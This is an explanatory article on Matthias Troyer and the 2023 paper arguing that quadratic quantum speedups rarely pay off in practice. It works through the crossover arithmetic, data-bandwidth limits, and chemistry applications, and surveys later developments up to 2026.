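# Matthias Troyer on separating quantum computing hype from practical quantum advantage

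## What does the 2023 article claim, and how was it received?

Matthias Troyer is a computational physicist who leads Microsoft's work on the architecture, software and applications of quantum computers. These machines use quantum mechanics to carry out certain calculations in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Companies and researchers have proposed them for drug design, finance, logistics, machine learning, weather forecasting and many other uses. In May 2023, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer published *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine. They examined which of these uses would still be faster on a quantum computer given how slow each quantum step is, and concluded that many of the most advertised ones would not, at least with the algorithms then known. The best candidates were problems that need little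 data and on which the quantum method's advantage grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Their main example is simulating molecules and materials.

### Qubits, oracles and speedups

A classical computer stores information in bits, which are each 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ weights, but measuring them yields only one string of 0s and 1s, so the machine cannot try every answer at once and print the right one. A quantum algorithm has to make the weights of the wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do that for only a few kinds of problem.

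Qubits are also fragile. Scientific American compares a qubit to a coin spinning on a shaking table, because vibration, heat or an electrical fluctuation can destroy its data. Physical qubits, the individual hardware devices, therefore make frequent errors. Error correction spreads one unit of information over many physical qubits so that the machine can find and repair errors as it runs. Together, those physical qubits act as one reliable logical qubit, and a computer that works on logical qubits is fault-tolerant. Each logical qubit requires up to 1,000 physical ones, according to *Quantum Computing's Hard, Cold Reality Check* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023).

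Many quantum and classical algorithms repeatedly evaluate one function, called the oracle, for instance to check whether a candidate answer is correct. If one key among a trillion opens a lock, a classical search has to call the oracle on the order of a trillion times. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs about a million calls, the square root of that number. This is a quadratic speedup, meaning about N steps instead of N². For factoring large numbers and simulating quantum systems, the best known quantum algorithms have a much larger, exponential speedup over the best known classical ones.

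Public discussion of quantum computing tends to conflate three largely unrelated achievements. "Quantum supremacy" means beating a classical computer at some task, however artificial. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks such experiments are useful for showing that quantum speedup is real. With that settled, Aaronson wrote in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, researchers can turn to more ambitious goals. An asymptotic speedup means that the number of steps grows more slowly for the quantum algorithm, so it needs fewer steps beyond some problem size. It does not specify that size or the running time in seconds. Practical quantum advantage, the standard that Hoefler and colleagues care about, means solving a problem of academic or commercial interest faster than a classical computer can, and within a tolerable time, which they limit to weeks.

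A quantum computer can also do real scientific work without outperforming a classical one. Scientific American's *What's a quantum computer good for, anyway?* describes a group that used 50 or fewer qubits on IBM's Heron processors to predict accurately how neutrons scatter from a magnetic crystal. The physicists noted that classical computers do the same job faster and more accurately.

### From computational physics to D-Wave

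Troyer took his doctorate at ETH Zurich in 1994, on computational approaches to high-temperature superconductors. He then went to Tokyo, where he simulated a model with 20,000 quantum spins on what was then the world's fastest supercomputer, and returned to ETH as a professor of computational physics. In 2004 he turned down a place in Microsoft's new quantum programme, though he consulted for it. In Physics Today's *Quantum computing researcher Matthias Troyer on his move from academia to industry* (2025), he recalled that by 2011 he was asking what a quantum computer might be worth commercially and what its applications were. He says almost nobody was working on those questions then. He eventually accepted an offer that Microsoft made in 2016. According to Microsoft's profile of him, he joined in 2017 and is accountable for the architecture of its quantum computer.

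Before that move, Troyer had helped to test a quantum annealer, a special-purpose device for optimisation that the Canadian company D-Wave was already selling. The user encodes a problem in the couplings between the qubits, and the device is designed to settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy, which represents the best answer. *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (Rønnow, Wang and colleagues, 2014), on which Troyer was senior author, compared a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits against classical processors on the same randomly generated problems of this kind. The classical processors used simulated annealing, a standard method that imitates slow cooling.

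Rønnow and colleagues measured speedup as a ratio, S(N) = C(N)/Q(N), where C(N) is the classical computing time for a problem of size N and Q(N) is the quantum device's time. A real speedup would make the ratio keep rising as N grows. Most of the paper concerns ways the ratio can rise without a real speedup. The D-Wave machine could not run for less than 20 microseconds, which was longer than small problems needed. This inflated its times on small problems, so its running time seemed to grow only slowly with problem size, which looked like a speedup. The machine also used more qubits for larger problems while the classical processor stayed the same size, so they divided by N to remove the advantage that came from parallel hardware alone. A fair test also needed a good classical program. An earlier comparison that favoured D-Wave had used general-purpose optimisation software on a single processor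 core. Troyer's group wrote the fast classical code, and during an earlier round of the dispute he asked Aaronson, in *D-Wave*, to credit his postdoc Sergei Isakov for it.

Across the whole set of problems, the team found no evidence of a quantum speedup. On individual problems, the device was sometimes up to ten times faster in pure annealing time, but in many cases it was at least a hundred times slower. One subset showed a hint of a speedup, but the excessive running time on small problems could have produced it. D-Wave's Colin Williams replied, in Scientific American's *Quantum Computer Fails Speed Test*, that the chosen problems were too easy to show the machine's strengths. The objection has some force because the result covers only one family of problems. Troyer also acknowledged this limit, saying the tests did not prove that the device could never have a speedup.

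A remark in that paper leads almost directly to the 2023 article. Rønnow and colleagues observed that the details of the hardware hardly matter when a speedup is exponential, because it outweighs any fixed disadvantage, but that they can decide the outcome when the speedup is smaller. The team could measure those details on D-Wave's hardware, but someone would have to estimate them in advance for the fault-tolerant computers that most proposed applications depend on.

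### The article's claims

Troyer had already been making such estimates in public. Microsoft advertised an earlier talk of his at Q2B, a quantum industry conference, under the title *Disentangling Hype from Reality*. In 2021, according to Russell (2021), in *ISC Keynote*, he said that classical computers performed roughly a billion times more operations per second than the quantum systems of the day. His co-authors also had ties to Microsoft. Torsten Hoefler, a supercomputing specialist, was a professor at ETH Zurich and a consulting researcher at Microsoft. Thomas Häner did the work as a Microsoft employee and then left for Amazon Web Services.

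They summarize their conclusions in three "key insights". First, most of today's quantum algorithms may never achieve a practical speedup, although chemistry and materials science have great potential. Second, quantum computers will suit "big compute" on small data, because moving data into and out of them is slow. Third, quadratic speedups such as Grover's are too small to give a practical advantage unless the whole stack of hardware and software improves substantially. The third insight weakened existing hopes the most, since a large share of the proposed applications rely on a quadratic speedup. It follows from comparing running times. A quantum computer takes fewer steps but spends far longer on each, so it finishes sooner only on problems above a certain size, and for a quadratic speedup that size is too large to be practical.

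Hoefler and colleagues reached these conclusions using assumptions that deliberately favour the quantum computer. Their classical computer is a single chip with the 54 billion transistors of an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor that data centres use by the thousand. Their quantum computer might exist within the next few decades. It has 10,000 logical qubits, completes a logical operation in 10 microseconds, can operate on all its qubits at the same time and can link any two of them directly. They acknowledge in a footnote that no known error-correction scheme permits that combination without slowing the machine down. They also count only the quantum computer's most demanding operations, leaving out additions, for example.

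An application that fails under assumptions this generous to quantum computers should also fail under realistic ones. Passing shows only that an application deserves a closer look, and for those cases the three recommend detailed estimates of the resources needed. However, the main comparison also makes two choices that favor the classical side. It uses a hypothetical chip built specially for the task, which outperforms the commercially available A100, and it assumes that the oracle splits into many pieces that run in parallel.

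### Microsoft's stake

On 1 May 2023 Troyer presented the findings to customers in a blog post, Microsoft's *Quantum Advantage*. He described the article's hypothetical machine as having about one million physical qubits and as similar to the one "Microsoft is engineering right now". That is 100 physical qubits for each logical qubit. At Spectrum's upper figure of 1,000, the same machine would need ten million physical qubits.

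Troyer argued in the post that chemistry and materials science alone would justify quantum computers, and he urged researchers to concentrate on them. He wrote that people with data-heavy problems would probably get the best results from the classical computing and AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. He put protein folding, drug design based on Grover's algorithm and weather prediction in that group. The article rules those uses out mainly because their quantum speedup is too small, so the post somewhat blurs that reason with the problem of handling large amounts of data. Classical computing could also help chemists in the meantime. Troyer cited work with the chemicals company Johnson Matthey, which had cut the turnaround of some fuel-cell calculations on Azure from six months to a week.

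Microsoft therefore stood to gain from both halves of the message. It hopes to sell a large fault-tolerant machine, so it benefits when customers believe that small, noisy ones will do little for them, and it loses nothing by sending the remaining customers to its classical cloud. But a company building quantum computers also has an obvious motive to talk up the market, and Troyer was telling part of that market to go elsewhere. Readers can also check the arithmetic, because the article gives its formulas and takes its classical figures from published specifications. Microsoft's commercial interest is a bigger concern for claims about its own hardware. Howlett (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* that in June 2026 the company unveiled a chip named Majorana 2 and set 2029 as its target for scalable, practical quantum computing, while outside physicists disputed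 that its qubits work at all. That September, Microsoft said it was providing qubits built on the chip to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for independent testing.

### Reception in 2023

On 2 May 2023, HPCwire, a trade publication covering supercomputing, welcomed the article and the blog post as a "much-needed dose of reality". It found it unclear whether the authors were optimistic or pessimistic, and noted how hard it is for a company to be frank about quantum computing while earning money from it.

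Specialists were less impressed by the article's novelty. In the ETH Board's interview *For very small problem sizes a classical computer is faster*, Hoefler said that the team were the first to identify exactly what quantum computers need for a real speed advantage. That is too strong, because the article itself credits Babbush and colleagues with a similar conclusion about quadratic speedups. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein agrees with the article's claim but complained that it did not credit him. In *Big computations on small data*, he quoted his 2016 blog post, which states that the interesting quantum computations are big computations on small data. He wrote to all three authors in May 2023 and received no answer, and the version they posted in July still did not credit him. Bernstein doubted that the observation was difficult enough to count as a key insight and suspected that others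 had made it before him.

In December, Troyer told Spectrum, for a piece on sceptics in and around the industry, that the article had made little impact among quantum researchers but that many of Microsoft's customers were grateful for a clearer picture of the realistic uses. Aaronson's comment in the same piece may explain why researchers reacted so little. He said that scepticism about quantum computing in machine learning, optimisation and finance "was always warranted", and that anyone just arriving at it was welcome. He was more hopeful about hardware, because a team from Harvard and the start-up QuEra had just made 48 logical qubits out of a 280-qubit processor.

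Troyer also told Spectrum that a number of companies, particularly in finance, had shrunk or closed their quantum teams. The magazine first reported that he had seen the same in the life sciences, but corrected this on 28 December to say that he had seen cuts only in finance. Even the corrected remark is weak evidence that the argument changed anyone's plans, because Troyer named no firms and gave no count. Yuval Boger, QuEra's marketing chief, had also noticed companies quietly moving resources away from quantum computing, which he attributed partly to excitement over large language models.

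A potential customer in the favoured field of chemistry was also cautious. Philipp Harbach, head of digital innovation at the German drug and chemicals company Merck KGaA, told Spectrum that his group had studied quantum computing for about six years and expected no significant effect on industry before fault-tolerant machines arrive. He said accurate simulation could help design new catalysts, but most of Merck's chemistry problems involve screening large numbers of molecules quickly, for which the approximations from classical computers are already good enough.

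## Why would a quadratic speedup not pay off?

A quadratic speedup reduces N² oracle calls to N, so whether it saves time depends on how much longer each call takes on the quantum computer. Hoefler and colleagues estimated this from how many basic operations per second each machine could perform at best. The operations they considered were multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers (a low-precision format common in machine learning), multiplying 32-bit integers, and single logical operations on bits, such as AND.

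### Operations per second

For the classical side, Troyer and his coauthors started from Nvidia's specifications for the A100, which work out to 195 trillion 16-bit operations a second. They then designed a hypothetical special-purpose chip with the same 54 billion transistors, half for control and half for multipliers. A 16-bit multiplier takes about 70,000 transistors, so about 387,000 multipliers fit. Each finishes an operation every 0.7 nanoseconds, and together they perform 550 trillion a second.

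The quantum computer is slow mainly because of error correction. Logical qubits can carry out some operations with little overhead, but the quantum version of AND, the Toffoli gate, uses up a specially prepared "magic state" each time. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, the machine has to multiply their 10-bit mantissas, which hold the significant digits. The circuit Hoefler and colleagues chose does this as ten additions in a row, each using 20 magic states, for a total of 200. At one state per 10-microsecond cycle, a multiplication takes 2 milliseconds.

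The magic states come from "factories" made of qubits. One factory takes up the space of 77 logical qubits and needs 5.5 cycles to produce a state, so a multiplier needs 5.5 factories to receive one every cycle. Those factories occupy 423.5 logical qubits, and storing the numbers takes another 50. Each multiplier therefore uses about 473 logical qubits, so 21 of them fit into the machine's 10,000. Each performs 500 multiplications a second, for a total of 10,500.

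In this calculation, each logical qubit also requires 1,922 physical qubits, so the whole machine would need about 19 million, far more than the one million that Troyer mentioned to Microsoft's customers.

| Operations per second | A100 | Special-purpose chip | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 195 trillion | 550 trillion | 10,500 |
| 32-bit integer | 9.75 trillion | 215 trillion | 830 |
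| Binary logic | 4,992 trillion | 77,000 trillion | 235,000 |

The last figure in the table seems to be a misprint, too low by a factor of ten. A single logical operation needs three qubits and 5.5 factories, so the machine can run 23 operations at once. Each takes one cycle, which gives 2.3 million operations a second. The article's methods section has almost the same rate, 2,350 billion operations in a million seconds. The rest of the calculation evidently uses the higher rate, so the misprint does not affect the article's conclusions.

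### The crossover

Suppose that each oracle call takes M operations, and that the quantum computer needs N calls where the classical one needs N^k. A quadratic speedup has k = 2, a cubic one k = 3 and a quartic one k = 4. If t_c and t_q are the average times per operation on the classical and quantum machines, the running times are:

- classical: N^k · M · t_c
- quantum: N · M · t_q

The quantum computer finishes first when N^(k−1) is greater than t_q/t_c, or in other words when

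N > (t_q/t_c)^(1/(k−1)).

For 16-bit multiplications, the special-purpose chip is about 52 billion times faster than the quantum computer, so with a quadratic speedup, N has to exceed about 52 billion calls before the quantum computer finishes first. With a cubic speedup, N has to exceed the square root of that ratio, about 229,000, and with a quartic speedup, the cube root, about 3,700.

For an oracle that consists of 1,000 multiplications, one call takes the quantum computer about 0.095 seconds. With a quadratic speedup, it catches up with the classical chip after 52 billion calls, which take about 158 years. It finishes first only on larger problems, which take even longer. The same oracle reaches its crossover after 6 hours with a cubic speedup and after 6 minutes with a quartic one. This accounts for Troyer's remark to IEEE Spectrum that a quadratic speedup could take centuries to pay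 off. With an exponential speedup, if the classical work doubles each time the problem grows by one unit, about 36 extra units make up for the factor of 52 billion.

Hoefler and colleagues present the same calculation the other way round. They set a time limit of a million seconds and ask how many operations an oracle call can contain if the quantum computer is to win within it. With times in seconds, the answer is

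M ≤ 10⁶ · (t_c/t_q^k)^(1/(k−1)).

| Most operations per oracle call | Binary logic | 16-bit floating point | 32-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic speedup | 68 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| Cubic speedup | 12,500,000 | 45,800 | 1,630 |
| Quartic speedup | 712,000,000 | 2,800,000 | 130,000 |

With a quadratic speedup, an oracle can contain only 68 logical operations. That is too few for even one multiplication, since the article's circuit for multiplying two 10-bit numbers takes 200. Troyer and his two coauthors conclude that a practical advantage needs at least a cubic or quartic speedup.

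Their prose is less precise than their formula. They describe the time limit of a million seconds as roughly two weeks, although it is 11.6 days. They also write that a single floating-point or integer operation pushes the crossover to "several months". The formula gives about two months for a 16-bit floating-point operation but about ten years for a 32-bit integer one, so they understated their case for integers.

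The choice of classical chip matters more. Against the A100 that Nvidia actually sells, the quadratic limit rises from 0.2 to about 0.6 for 16-bit multiplications and from 68 to about 1,060 for binary logic operations. That many binary operations is still only enough for about five short multiplications, though it might be enough for an oracle that does a simple bit check. The case against quadratic speedups is therefore strongest for problems that involve arithmetic.

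### Faster machines and more machines

For comparisons with a single chip, Hoefler and colleagues go too far when they say that their conclusions would hold even if quantum technology improved by "multiple orders of magnitude". With a quadratic speedup, the limit on operations per call grows with the square of the quantum computer's speed. A machine 100 times faster would raise that limit 10,000-fold, from 0.2 to about 2,000 16-bit multiplications. The oracle with 1,000 multiplications would reach its crossover in about six days.

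However, the classical side can use more chips. In an exhaustive search, each chip can check its own share of the candidates, so 10,000 chips work 10,000 times faster than one. That would move the crossover from six days back to 158 years. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the quantum computer costs, which nobody knows yet.

Adding quantum computers speeds up a search much less than adding classical chips does. Suppose 100 quantum computers share a search through a trillion keys. Each searches ten billion keys, which takes Grover's algorithm about 100,000 calls, compared with a million for the whole list. The search is only 10 times faster, whereas 100 classical chips would make it 100 times faster. This is because Grover's algorithm increases the weight of the right answer by a roughly equal amount at each step, and the chance of measuring that answer is the square of its weight.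 A run one tenth as long has only about a hundredth of the chance of success, so splitting the work into short runs loses most of the benefit. Against 10,000 classical chips, you would need 10,000 quantum computers to keep the crossover time the same as with one of each.

A single larger quantum computer does better if the oracle can be split into parts that run in parallel. With 1,000 multipliers instead of 21, the machine could do all the multiplications in the example at once, and the crossover against one classical chip would fall to about 25 days. But it would need about 470,000 logical qubits.

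Some oracles cannot be split into parallel operations because each operation needs the result of the one before, so the classical chip loses most of its advantage. Hoefler and colleagues model the worst case with a classical computer that performs only one operation per cycle, or two billion a second, about 100,000 times slower than the A100 on 16-bit arithmetic. They write that with a quadratic speedup the oracle would still be limited to "several thousands" of operations, but their formula gives about 55,000 if the quantum computer keeps all 21 of its multipliers busy, and 125 if it also has to do one multiplication at a time.

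Troyer and his coauthors call this case extremely unrealistic. They are right for search problems, because a classical chip can check many candidates at once even when the steps within each check must run one after another. The exception would be a problem in which each oracle call also depends on the result of the previous one.

### Google's earlier estimate

Two years earlier, Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google had reached much the same conclusion in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2021). They considered a modest early fault-tolerant computer instead of a large one decades away. They assumed superconducting qubits and the surface code, a widely studied error-correction scheme for qubits on a flat grid. This machine takes about 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate, so it performs about 5,900 a second, compared with 2.3 million on the machine in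 the 2023 article. Their classical computer was also much weaker than the one in that article, starting with a single processor core.

Their first example is an oracle with only 100 Toffoli gates, fewer than they think any interesting problem would need. One call takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on the classical core. With a quadratic speedup, the crossover comes after 2.4 hours. But error correction alone would probably need thousands of classical cores, and if 3,000 cores worked on the problem instead, the crossover would come after about a year.

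The second example is a quantum version of simulated annealing for an optimisation problem with 512 variables. A step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core. The classical figure relies on techniques from annealing code that Troyer, Isakov and two colleagues had published. The table shows the crossover times for different speedups and amounts of classical parallelism.

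| Simulated annealing | One core | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic speedup | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic speedup | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic speedup | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm. Babbush and colleagues do not expect a quartic speedup for annealing and included that case to show how much the exponent matters. They found the prospects ambiguous for cubic speedups and promising for quartic ones.

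They were also more careful than the 2023 article about what could overturn the result. Their strongest conclusions assume that the classical computer can gain a factor of 1,000 or more from parallelism, and they say that quadratic speedups would have better prospects on problems where it cannot. They then calculated the effect of faster gates while holding the classical gain at 1,000. The annealing crossover falls from 880 years to 8.8 years with gates 10 times faster, to 32 days with gates 100 times faster, and to 7.7 hours with gates 1,000 times faster. At 100 times, they would not say that a quadratic advantage is ruled out for every algorithm. Gates 1,000 times faster would make the situation "materially different", in their words, but would probably take a significant breakthrough. Their claim therefore covers only the first several generations of fault-tolerant computers, and the calculations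 support it better than they support the 2023 article's claim about multiple orders of magnitude.

### Better classical algorithms

The power k describes the quantum speedup over the best known classical algorithm, so it falls whenever somebody finds a better one. If a new method reduced the classical work in the earlier example from N³ calls to N², the crossover time would rise from 6 hours to 158 years on the same hardware.

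Classical algorithms for a problem called 3-SAT improved strikingly in October 2026. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be assigned values that meet every condition on a list. Each condition involves three of the variables and requires at least one of them to have a specified value. There are 2^n possible assignments, and Grover's algorithm needs about 2^(n/2) steps, or roughly 1.41^n, to search them. Classical algorithms that avoid exhaustive search already needed only about 1.31^n steps, so plain Grover search was slower even before 2026, although quantum methods can speed up some of those classical algorithms too.

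Most researchers believed the exponential time hypothesis, that the classical running time would always have the form 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. AI models at two companies separately refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a classical algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so it takes fewer steps than Grover's algorithm on large enough inputs. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as order n·log log n/√(log n).

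Neither algorithm is usable. OpenAI's exponent shrinks very slowly relative to n. Even if the constant in front of it were 1, it would not stay below Grover's n/2 until n reached about 2^256, or 10^77. The actual algorithm is much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from its parameters that it performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions).

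*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines the version of 3-SAT that counts solutions, with as many clauses as variables. It lowers the size at which the algorithm's proven bound beats the best earlier algorithms from about 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. That is still around 10^126 clauses, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the universe. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) uses the established term "galactic algorithms" for methods like these, which are efficient on paper but impossible to run in practice.

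The 2026 results don't change how quantum and classical computers compare on problems of realistic size, because the better growth rate only helps on problems too large to solve. A quadratic quantum speedup has the same weakness in a far milder form.

They also do not extend to every hard problem. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Even for 3-SAT, there may be a limit to how much further classical algorithms can improve. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still plausible that no algorithm can reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99.

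## Why must the data be small, and which applications remain?

A large enough speedup can make up for a quantum computer's slow arithmetic by cutting the number of steps, but not for its slow reading when both quantum and classical machines have to read the same data. Hoefler and colleagues therefore require that a problem need little data as well as allow a super-quadratic speedup.

### The bandwidth limit

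They estimate I/O bandwidth, the rate at which data can move into and out of a computer, by assuming that reading a bit takes one gate (a single logical operation) and that all 10,000 logical qubits can read at once. A gate takes 10 microseconds, so the quantum computer reads 10,000 bits every 10 microseconds, or 1 gigabit a second. Nvidia's A100 reads 10,000 gigabits a second. A terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, would take the A100 0.8 seconds to load and the quantum computer about 2.2 hours. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it leaves no qubits for computing.

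Many tasks on large data, such as finding a record, take a classical computer little more than one pass through the file. A quantum computer that also needs a full pass is about 10,000 times slower at every file size, so there is no crossover. This is true even though the gap is far smaller than the factor of 52 billion in 16-bit arithmetic, and the quantum computer could read 125 terabytes once in a million seconds.

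Grover search of a stored database does even worse, because it needs many passes. An ordinary memory takes one address and returns its contents. Grover's algorithm needs quantum random access memory (QRAM), which takes a superposition of all addresses and returns the matching superposition of contents. Every stored item has to influence the result of every query, so the hardware has to act on all of them each time. According to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the amount of hardware multiplied by the time required generally grows in proportion to the number of entries, even in the best known fault-tolerant design.

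Grover's algorithm needs about 32,000 queries to search a database of a billion one-bit entries. At 1 gigabit a second, each query takes one second, so the search lasts about nine hours. The A100 reads the whole list in a tenth of a millisecond. A larger QRAM could act on more entries at once, but a classical machine of similar size could also search them in parallel. Searching for the key to a lock avoids this problem because the oracle checks each key by calculation instead of reading a list, but the speedup is still only quadratic.

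### Linear equations

Solving large systems of linear equations on a quantum computer once looked like a way to speed up data analysis exponentially. In 2009 Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published a quantum algorithm whose running time grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns, N, if the matrix of coefficients is suitably structured. Standard classical methods take time at least proportional to N.

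For a trillion unknowns, the quantum algorithm produces a state of 40 qubits whose weights are proportional to the trillion values of the solution. Measuring the state gives only a sample from it. Repeated runs can estimate a single summary figure, such as the total energy of a vibrating structure, but recovering the whole solution takes at least on the order of a trillion measurements. Loading a trillion coefficients from memory also takes on the order of a trillion steps. In both cases the running time again grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns, which eliminates the exponential speedup. The speedup remains only if the machine can compute the coefficients from a short description and the user needs limited information about the answer.

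The algorithm inspired hundreds of others for machine learning and optimisation. Huang and colleagues recount that, from 2018 onwards, researchers found classical methods that matched some of them, including one for recommending products. The classical methods sample large entries in the data more often than small ones, so they don't need to read everything either. The original algorithm still has a superpolynomial advantage (one that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size), provided quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones at all. But many of its proposed uses turned out to offer only modest speedups.

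### Which applications pass

Hoefler and colleagues apply both tests to the uses that companies and researchers most often propose.

| Application | Known quantum speedup | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating molecules, materials and other quantum systems | Exponential | Most promising |
| Code-breaking with Shor's algorithm | Exponential | Promising |
| Highly structured linear equations | Exponential | Only with computed input and limited output |
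| Many methods of training machine learning models | Quadratic | Unlikely |
| Drug design and protein folding with Grover's algorithm | Quadratic | Unlikely |
| Monte Carlo methods, which estimate quantities by random sampling | Quadratic | Unlikely |
| Turbulent flow, weather and climate | Quadratic | Unlikely |
| Database search with Grover's algorithm | Quadratic | Unlikely, and also limited by bandwidth |

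The negative verdicts apply to current quantum algorithms, so a better algorithm could reverse them. They also rule out particular methods more than whole industries. For example, searching through candidate drugs with Grover's algorithm fails the test, but simulating how one drug molecule binds to its target is a chemistry problem and could pass. Code-breaking easily meets the small-data requirement, since a typical public key is only 2,048 bits long.

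A general-purpose method could improve on Grover's algorithm only so much. The article cites a theorem by Scott Aaronson and colleagues that if a quantum algorithm needs N oracle calls, some classical algorithm needs at most on the order of N⁴. The oracle here is a black box that an algorithm can call but not inspect. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions that have an answer for every possible black box, so it does not apply if the problem comes with a guarantee about what is inside. Shor's algorithm depends on a guarantee that the function it evaluates repeats at a regular interval, and finding that interval reveals the factors. An exponential speedup therefore has to exploit some special structure. A quartic speedup would be enough for the crossover test, but it is impossible for plain search because Grover's algorithm is already optimal.

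### How much chemistry needs a quantum computer?

The main task in quantum chemistry is to find a molecule's ground-state energy, the lowest energy its electrons can have. Chemists use these energies to work out which reactions occur and how fast. They usually want "chemical accuracy", an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole.

The exponential speedup assumed in the 2023 article was already in doubt. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined phase estimation, the standard quantum algorithm. It needs a starting state that resembles the true ground state, and more repetitions when the resemblance is weaker. For iron-sulphur clusters, the ground state's weight in the best simple starting state fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms. In the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom,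 the weight was about one in ten million, which implies roughly ten million repetitions.

Finding a better starting state takes classical computation, and a classical method that can find one may also be able to calculate the energy. Classical approximations also seemed to scale well on many other molecules and materials. Lee and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of an exponential speedup across chemistry. Chemistry remains a candidate because the crossover calculation requires only a cubic or quartic speedup, but there is less margin than an exponential speedup would provide.

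In 2017, Troyer, the chemist Markus Reiher and three colleagues proposed the FeMo-cofactor as a problem for quantum computers. It sits in nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and it became a standard benchmark. In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues estimated the energy of the usual 152-qubit model on classical computers, in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. They found that the model was difficult mostly because it has many competing electron arrangements, each fairly simple. They ranked these arrangements with calculations that needed little computing power, applied two independent high-accuracy methods to the best candidates, and extrapolated from the results. The estimated uncertainty was about 1.25 kilocalories per mole.

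At the full theoretical speed of Frontier, an American supercomputer, the most demanding set of calculations would take 46 seconds, while the best quantum estimate was 8.6 hours. However, the classical result depends on extrapolations that no formal theory supports. Without extrapolating, Frontier would need about 23 hours to reach the same accuracy with one of the two methods and, if memory were unlimited, an estimated 21 seconds with the other. The ranking also helps the quantum computation by supplying a starting state with an overlap of about 0.45 with the lowest-energy states, so a few repetitions might be enough.

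In the newest comparison, *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) calculated the hourly price above which a fault-tolerant quantum computer would be more expensive than classical computing. At an optimistic $7,000 an hour, classical computing was cheaper for six of seven systems. One was a ruthenium catalyst modelled with 100 electrons in 100 orbitals. The quantum computer would need 4.8 days and cost about $800,000. The classical calculation took 30 days of single-core computing time, or little more than a day if split evenly across 24 cores. For the seventh system, the FeMo-cofactor, which was cheaper depended on the classical method and the extrapolation.

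These prices assume a trapped-ion machine, a slow type of hardware. A machine ten times faster could cost ten times as much per hour and break even at the same point. Koh and colleagues also found that published classical reference energies for one model of the enzyme cytochrome P450 were wrong by about 20 times chemical accuracy, although the calculations had appeared to converge. With enough resources and a good starting state, phase estimation can guarantee a limit on its error within a given model, so it could be valuable as a check even where it costs more.

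Classical computers may also remain sufficient for other chemical families for some time. In *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry*, Harper, Ryabinkin and colleagues (2025) ran an algorithm designed for quantum computers on classical processors and applied it to light-emitting compounds of iridium and platinum. They found that classical processors could handle these compounds up to about 200 logical qubits.

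Reiher has since argued for a different goal. In *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry* (Castaldo and Reiher, 2026), he and Davide Castaldo write that hardly any chemical problem depends on a single very accurate calculation. Chemists combine many results, most of them on molecules that classical methods already handle well. Philipp Harbach described Merck's needs similarly in 2023. Castaldo and Reiher conclude that the goal should be quantum computers that can run routine calculations on arbitrary molecules, many at a time. Such computers would be useful to far more chemists, but the price per calculation would matter much more.

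Another response is to look for quantities that are harder to compute than the ground-state energy, as *Quantum Computing Beyond Ground State Electronic Structure* (2025) does. How a molecule's electrons change over time is a plausible candidate, because entanglement tends to grow as the system evolves, which makes its state harder to store on a classical computer. On the evidence so far, chemistry remains a strong candidate for quantum computing, but for fewer and less certain problems than the 2023 article suggests.

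### The 2026 compendium

In October 2026 Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues published *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, a reference work for specialists in other fields who want to know whether a quantum computer could help them. Troyer is one of its 21 co-authors, along with Ryan Babbush and others from Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. The *Compendium* takes as its working assumption that practical quantum advantage "will likely require a super-quadratic speedup". This is more cautious than the 2023 article, which called it a clear conclusion that quadratic speedups are not enough.

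To qualify, a problem needs good evidence of a super-quadratic speedup in running time over the best known classical algorithm. There must be an efficient way to check the answer with a classical computer, another quantum computer or an experiment. If the speedup depends on an oracle, somebody must know how to compute it efficiently. The conditions on individual entries also limit data. For linear equations, the time to load the matrix must grow no faster than a power of log N, and an answer ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many measurements.

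The compendium sorts its entries using a scheme from Babbush, King and colleagues (2025), in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, which divides the path to a useful application into five stages:

- Stage I: someone discovers a quantum algorithm in an abstract setting.
- Stage II: researchers can generate specific problem instances on which it should beat the best classical methods.
- Stage III: they connect such instances to a real use.
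- Stage IV: they work out and reduce the exact number of qubits and operations.
- Stage V: somebody puts the application to work.

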